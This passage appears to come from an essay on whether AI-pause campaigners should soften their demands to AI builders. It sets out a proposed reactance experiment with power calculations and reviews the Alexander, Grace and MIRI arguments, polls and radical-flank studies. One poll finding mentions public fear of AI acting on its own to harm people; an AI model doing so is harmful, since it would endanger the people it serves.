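People may say they support a pause without being willing to do anything about it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* includes a plan for a survey of when researchers would act on their concerns. The team could use such a survey to choose an action that some builders would take and others would refuse.

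Signing a statement is the obvious candidate. *Pacing the Frontier* shows that AI company employees will do so in large numbers, but its text would be a poor choice for this experiment. It is a request to the US government for tools to pace AI, so changing "we request" to "you must" would order the government, rather than builders, to act. The request is also much smaller than a six-month stop. People who have just refused a large request are slightly more likely to accept a smaller one, so the letters might seem to increase support simply because their request was larger.

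The team would do better to offer everyone, including the group without a letter, the same one-sentence statement supporting a six-month stop. It should publish the statement and send it to the companies, since a fake petition would deceive the people who signed. Keeping names confidential until enough people had signed, as in the conditional pledge, would make signing less risky for employees but also a less demanding test of their commitment.

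Measuring again a few weeks later would be useful, because builders who were angry on the day may have calmed down, and some who signed may have changed their minds.

### How many people would it take?

The answer depends on how large an effect the team wants to find. Experimenters often aim for 80% power, which means that if the effect is real and as large as they assume, they have an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result. For a correlation r, the number of people needed in total is about

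$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{z}\right)^2 + 3, \qquad z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power. For small correlations, z is almost the same as r.

In health research, forceful wording correlates with reactance at about r = .20. Detecting a correlation of that size would take 194 people, or 97 for each wording. The estimated effect of forceful wording on persuasion through anger is smaller, at r = .048, and detecting it would take about 3,400 people. If half of all readers are persuaded, a correlation of .048 means a gap of 4.8 percentage points between the two wordings. With 1,700 people in each group, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 1.7 points, so a 4.8-point gap would usually be detectable, but with 97 in each group, chance differences of 7 points would be common and would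 hide it.

Testing whether efficacy information prevents the harm from commanding wording takes many more people, because researchers have to measure the effect of a command both with and without the information, then compare the two.

| What the team wants to detect | Assumed effect | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| A command increases reactance | r = .20 | 194 |
| Efficacy information removes that increase completely | r = .20 without it, 0 with it | About 750 |
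| Efficacy information halves that increase | r = .20 without it, .10 with it | About 3,000 |
| A command reduces persuasion | r = .048 | About 3,400 |
| Efficacy information removes that reduction completely | r = .048 without it, 0 with it | About 13,600 |

These numbers exclude the group that receives no letter. With 850 people in that group, the team could detect a boomerang effect of about 6 percentage points among the 1,700 who read a command, but would probably miss a smaller one.

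Few people may sign the statement, and the signing rate affects how large a gap a correlation of .048 represents. About 10% of the Anthropic employees listed on LinkedIn signed "Pacing the Frontier". If 10% of builders signed on average, the correlation would represent a gap of about 3 percentage points between groups, such as 11.4% against 8.6%. The team would still need about 3,400 people to detect it.

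The figure of .048 may also be wrong for AI builders, because it covers only the effect that passes through anger. A study would need about 850 people if the total effect on builders were twice as large, and more than 3,400 if it were smaller than .048.

### Could anyone recruit enough AI builders?

The 2,778 people in the AI Impacts survey would be more than enough to detect reactance. If they were split between a command and a polite request, the chance of detecting the effect on persuasion would be about 72%, slightly below the usual target. Testing all five groups would require 4,250 people. O'Donovan and colleagues had almost exactly that many usable responses, but they had to invite 99,516 people.

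The leading laboratories may not have enough staff willing to take part. Recruiting 3,400 people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would mean persuading about 13% of the roughly 26,000 employees in Trask's estimate, many of whom don't do research. Those 3,400 people would also be almost three times the number who signed "Pacing the Frontier".

The study would need fewer people if builders rated their support for a pause before reading the letter as well as after. Much of the variation in the later ratings comes from opinions builders already held, and the team could use the earlier ratings to adjust for it. If the two ratings correlated at .7, about 1,700 people would be enough instead of 3,400. The reduction would probably be smaller for signing, because support predicts signing less precisely than it predicts a later rating. Builders might also stick to their first rating to seem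 consistent, which would hide some of the letter's effect.

The invitation also affects who takes part. An email headed "Should we stop AI before it kills us?" would put off people like Dietterich. A neutral invitation to a study of opinions about AI policy should attract a wider range of builders. Recruiting at public events about AI risk would draw too many people who are already worried. Before a Harvard event, audience members put the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment at 50.5% on average, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The average for a similar question in the AI Impacts survey was 16.2%.

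Colleagues at a laboratory might compare their letters and discover the experiment. To make this less likely, the team could show each letter only on a private survey page and collect most answers within a few days. Giving everyone in an office the same version would prevent this, but colleagues tend to have similar opinions, so the team would need even more people.

A smaller study of about 200 employees who train large models is more realistic, and could show whether commands provoke reactance in them at all. It would not show whether they react more strongly than other people, because a result of r = .20 from 194 people is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .06 to .33.

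The team could test persuasion separately on several thousand researchers from universities and smaller companies, but might underestimate the effect on researchers at the largest laboratories. In the speed-limit experiment, only the students who were frequent drivers reacted to the proposed law, and most academics have no large training run to give up. The team should ask all participants whether they train models that the pause would cover, and report separate results for those who do.

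## Should campaigners soften their demand to keep builders on side?

Nobody has measured how much support a blunt demand loses among AI builders. People who worry about AI have argued since at least 2022 about whether to confront AI companies or stay on good terms with them. Builders' goodwill matters a great deal if campaigners want companies to hold back voluntarily, and less if they want voters to press for a law. Campaigners give up very little by softening their tone, but if they ask for less, they may win an agreement that doesn't make anyone safer.

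### The case for staying on good terms

Scott Alexander made the case for caution in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Readers often asked him why people who feared that AI could end the world didn't treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies. He asked readers to imagine that Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. He thought AI was like that, because two of the biggest teams working on safety were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies making AI more capable.

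Part of his answer was that the companies could withdraw their help. They funded safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and they were listening to a proposal for a shared policy on publishing dangerous results. He also worried about students, academics and open-source programmers, who were mostly neutral or positive about safety work. If campaigners did all they could to prevent AI research, these people might come to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, "as a hostile faction trying to destroy their way of life".

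The remark about oilmen comes closest to describing reactance, since people who think their way of life is under attack see many freedoms threatened at once. But the comparison may exaggerate the conflict. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, points out that AI safety researchers and AI builders are much closer in outlook than environmentalists and oil companies. Both want a technological utopia and see AI as the best way to build it. Campaigners who share that hope can honestly tell builders they want advanced AI to exist one day, which makes a halt look less like the end of a career.

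Alexander's other main argument, which does not depend on reactance, was that a campaign of shame would do most harm to the companies most susceptible to it, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders slowed down or their employees quit, less careful companies such as Facebook would take the lead. Using invented dates, he asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. But he conceded that a delay from 2030 to 2060 might allow a revolution in safety research.

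A gentler tone would not solve this problem, and would make the problem worse if it persuaded more people at the careful companies to stop. The remedy is a slowdown that binds every company, which Alexander was willing to accept even if it meant rules that favoured a few large firms.

Later events have only partly tested Alexander's fears. Campaigners have since called for a pause, a shutdown and a ban, but AI companies have not stopped cooperating on safety, and Anthropic has agreed to let in outside evaluators. However, only part of the safety movement made those demands, while Alexander was imagining the whole movement turning hostile. His guess about which companies would be responsive looks good, since the heads of all three supported a slower pace in 2026, while Zuckerberg, whose company Meta owns Facebook, did not.

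### The case for bluntness

Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied to Alexander and others in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She thought people around her who feared AI had been wrong to show so little interest in slowing it down. Alexander had described opposing the companies as betraying allies. Grace answered that if builders reacted badly to a call for slower progress, this would show that they might punish campaigners for it, not that campaigners had betrayed anyone.

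Grace also thought slowing down could include AI researchers agreeing not to build certain systems until they had strong evidence of safety, and people and money moving to other projects. Both depend on builders' own decisions, so her position doesn't require campaigners to treat builders as enemies.

In May 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a communications strategy that aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Several people had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic. The manager refused, partly because many other organisations already took that approach, as did people who agreed with MIRI in private but softened their message in public. MIRI also thought that audiences notice when someone is manipulating them, and that only "the full unvarnished message" would persuade governments to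 take such drastic steps.

MIRI accepted that some people might discount its views or stop inviting it to meetings, at least for a while. Its main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by their advisers and the public. It did not expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts, or think it had to. But it wanted to reach very technical people, whom it considered its best advocates and expected to hold its arguments to a high standard. Some of them presumably build AI, so MIRI could still lose some of these advocates by putting builders off.

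The bluntness MIRI defends is mostly about the danger. It wants policymakers to understand that misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) "will kill everyone, including their children" if it becomes smarter than we are. This is frightening, but it isn't an order. In the health experiments, frightening messages raised support by more than commanding ones lowered it. MIRI could drop every "must" addressed to builders and still say exactly how bad it thinks the danger is.

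The strategy also mentioned plans for a short book. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, no matter who built it, and that countries should agree to ban it worldwide.

The word "anyone" in the title reflects Yudkowsky and Soares's main disagreement with Alexander. He wanted to protect the careful companies' lead because he thought they would at least try whatever safety methods existed. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, those methods would fail and the careful company would kill everyone too, so protecting its lead would achieve little. People who disagree about whether to offend AI companies may therefore be disagreeing about whether a careful company's safety methods could work.

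Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they responded to critics who "tell us that our work will destroy the world". Their complaint, as the title indicates, is that nobody could test the critics' predictions. They may also have resented the criticism, but politer wording would not make a prediction of extinction easier to test.

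### Whom do campaigners need to persuade?

For years, people working on AI safety mostly talked to researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. A movement like that loses much of its influence if builders stop listening, so annoying them is riskier for it than for a movement with public support.

Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), a poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, found that 64% thought it was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep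 AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of those surveyed in February already chose "too quickly", seven months before the heads of the largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace. Pew also recorded 16% as "not sure", so we can't tell from the two polls whether opinion changed between them.

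People who think AI is moving too fast may not want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. A year earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), just under two thirds of respondents had supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proved it safe. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, and the survey's wording may have made a pause sound like an ordinary precaution. Both findings may also be true, since a person can want to pause the most advanced AI without stopping the rest. Either way, campaigners who want voters' support have good reason to explain which systems they would stop and when the halt would end, whether or not builders object.

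Majority support in a poll is also not enough to pass a law. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and 67% of adults disapprove of how he handles AI. But AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle it well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, so neither party has an obvious lead on AI to protect. The questions about speed also don't measure how many people would change their vote over how fast AI is developed.

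If legislators did take up a ban, builders could still make it harder to pass or to enforce. Companies would have a financial reason to lobby against it however politely campaigners spoke. Losing builders' expert advice is a bigger worry, because legislators would have to decide which training runs to forbid and how to detect hidden ones, and many of the people with that knowledge work for AI companies. People in the Future of Life Institute survey ranked international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations above the companies when asked who should decide how advanced AI develops. Those bodies could answer some of the technical questions without builders, but they would know less about the newest models.

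Voluntary restraint depends entirely on builders. The conditional pledge for AI researchers would fail if too many engineers refused to sign it because they were annoyed with its organisers. Campaigners may also need support from voters and builders at the same time, and can't easily speak to them separately. A speech telling voters that AI companies "must be stopped" will soon reach the companies' staff too.

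### Does a call for a ban make a slowdown look moderate?

Campaigners could defend an extreme demand by arguing that it makes other people's demands look reasonable. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its "radical flank", and have long disagreed about whether it helps or hurts the moderates. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people.

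In the second experiment, participants first read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years, and others that it wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Some read that its members held peaceful marches, and others that they damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group that lobbied governments and educated the public. The table shows average support for this moderate group on a 100-point scale.

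| What the first group wanted | First group peaceful | First group violent or destructive |
|---|---|---|
| A 15-year phase-out | 68.44 | 73.52 |
| An end to fossil fuels within a year | 70.19 | 72.80 |

Violent or destructive tactics by the first group raised support for the moderates by about four points. Using the same conversion as for forceful wording, that is about 53 people in 100 against 47. Participants saw the moderates' tactics as less radical by comparison and identified more with the moderates. The first group's demands made no significant difference to support for the moderates. The first experiment, on animal rights, gave the same result.

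Banning AI is a radical aim, but MIRI pursues it through books and meetings. These experiments therefore don't support the claim that demanding a ban wins sympathy for people who ask for a slowdown. They also didn't find that a radical aim damages moderates, which may somewhat reassure anyone who fears that MIRI will discredit more cautious groups. However, participants read about the two groups one after the other, which probably strengthened the contrast between them. Simpson and colleagues suggest that radicals could hurt moderates if opponents convince the public that they are all one group. A builder who calls everyone worried about AI a "doomer" encourages that impression.

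The results don't justify violence, which reduced support for the first group. An earlier paper, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, found in three experiments that extreme tactics also reduced support for the cause. It counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, so campaigners who insult builders might put the public off even without violence.

Radical aims also reduced support for the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, average support was 4.46 when the group wanted better farm conditions and less meat-eating, and 2.53 when it wanted people to stop using animals altogether. Switching from peaceful to radical tactics lowered support less (3.94 against 2.99). A ban on superintelligence might not be as unpopular, because most participants presumably ate meat, whereas very few voters train large models. AI builders would have to give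 something up, but their nearest counterparts in the climate experiment would be fossil fuel workers, and it did not examine them separately.

### Asking politely and asking for less

Removing commands might win back the four or so supporters in a hundred that forceful wording lost in health research, without changing the request. Asking for less is a different kind of decision, because it changes what happens if builders or governments agree. A rough way to compare two requests is

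$$\text{expected benefit} = \text{chance of agreement} \times \text{share of the risk removed}$$

Campaigners who agree about psychology can still disagree about what to ask for. The choice depends heavily on how much danger each measure would remove, which research on reactance does not address. As an invented example, suppose a worldwide halt has a 5% chance of agreement and would remove 60% of the risk, for an expected reduction of 3%. A short delay before each new model might have a 50% chance of agreement but remove only 2% of the risk, for an expected reduction of 1%. If the delay removed 10% of the risk, its expected reduction would be 5%, and it would be the better request. If politeness raised the chance of a halt from 5% to 5.5%, the halt's expected reduction would rise only from 3% to 3.3%.

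The main objection to a milder demand is MIRI's fear that the usual political bargaining would turn any serious law into "ineffective compromises". A weak agreement could even do harm if governments took it as proof that they had dealt with the problem, or if builders cited it to justify refusing anything more.

A small first step can also make a larger one possible. MIRI's strategy included a "less dramatic request" for governments and laboratories to install an "off-switch". This meant international controls on computing power, and procedures for using them, that would let governments halt dangerous AI development if they ever decided to. AI company employees asked the US government for something similar in 2026. An unused off-switch removes no risk, but a halt would be very hard to enforce without one. MIRI made this request alongside its call for a shutdown, so it did not have to pretend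 that the smaller step was enough.

Other people ask for less because they think a milder policy is better. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that slowing AI progress is more sensible than halting it. One reader preferred to wait until there was broad agreement that scientists understood the most powerful existing systems, rather than let progress continue at a steady rate whether or not anyone understood it. A steady slowdown would only delay dangerous AI, and the delay would help only if people used the time to learn how to control it.

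When a builder tells campaigners that she would support them if they were "more reasonable", they should ask her what demand she would sign, and then decide whether meeting that demand would make anyone safer.
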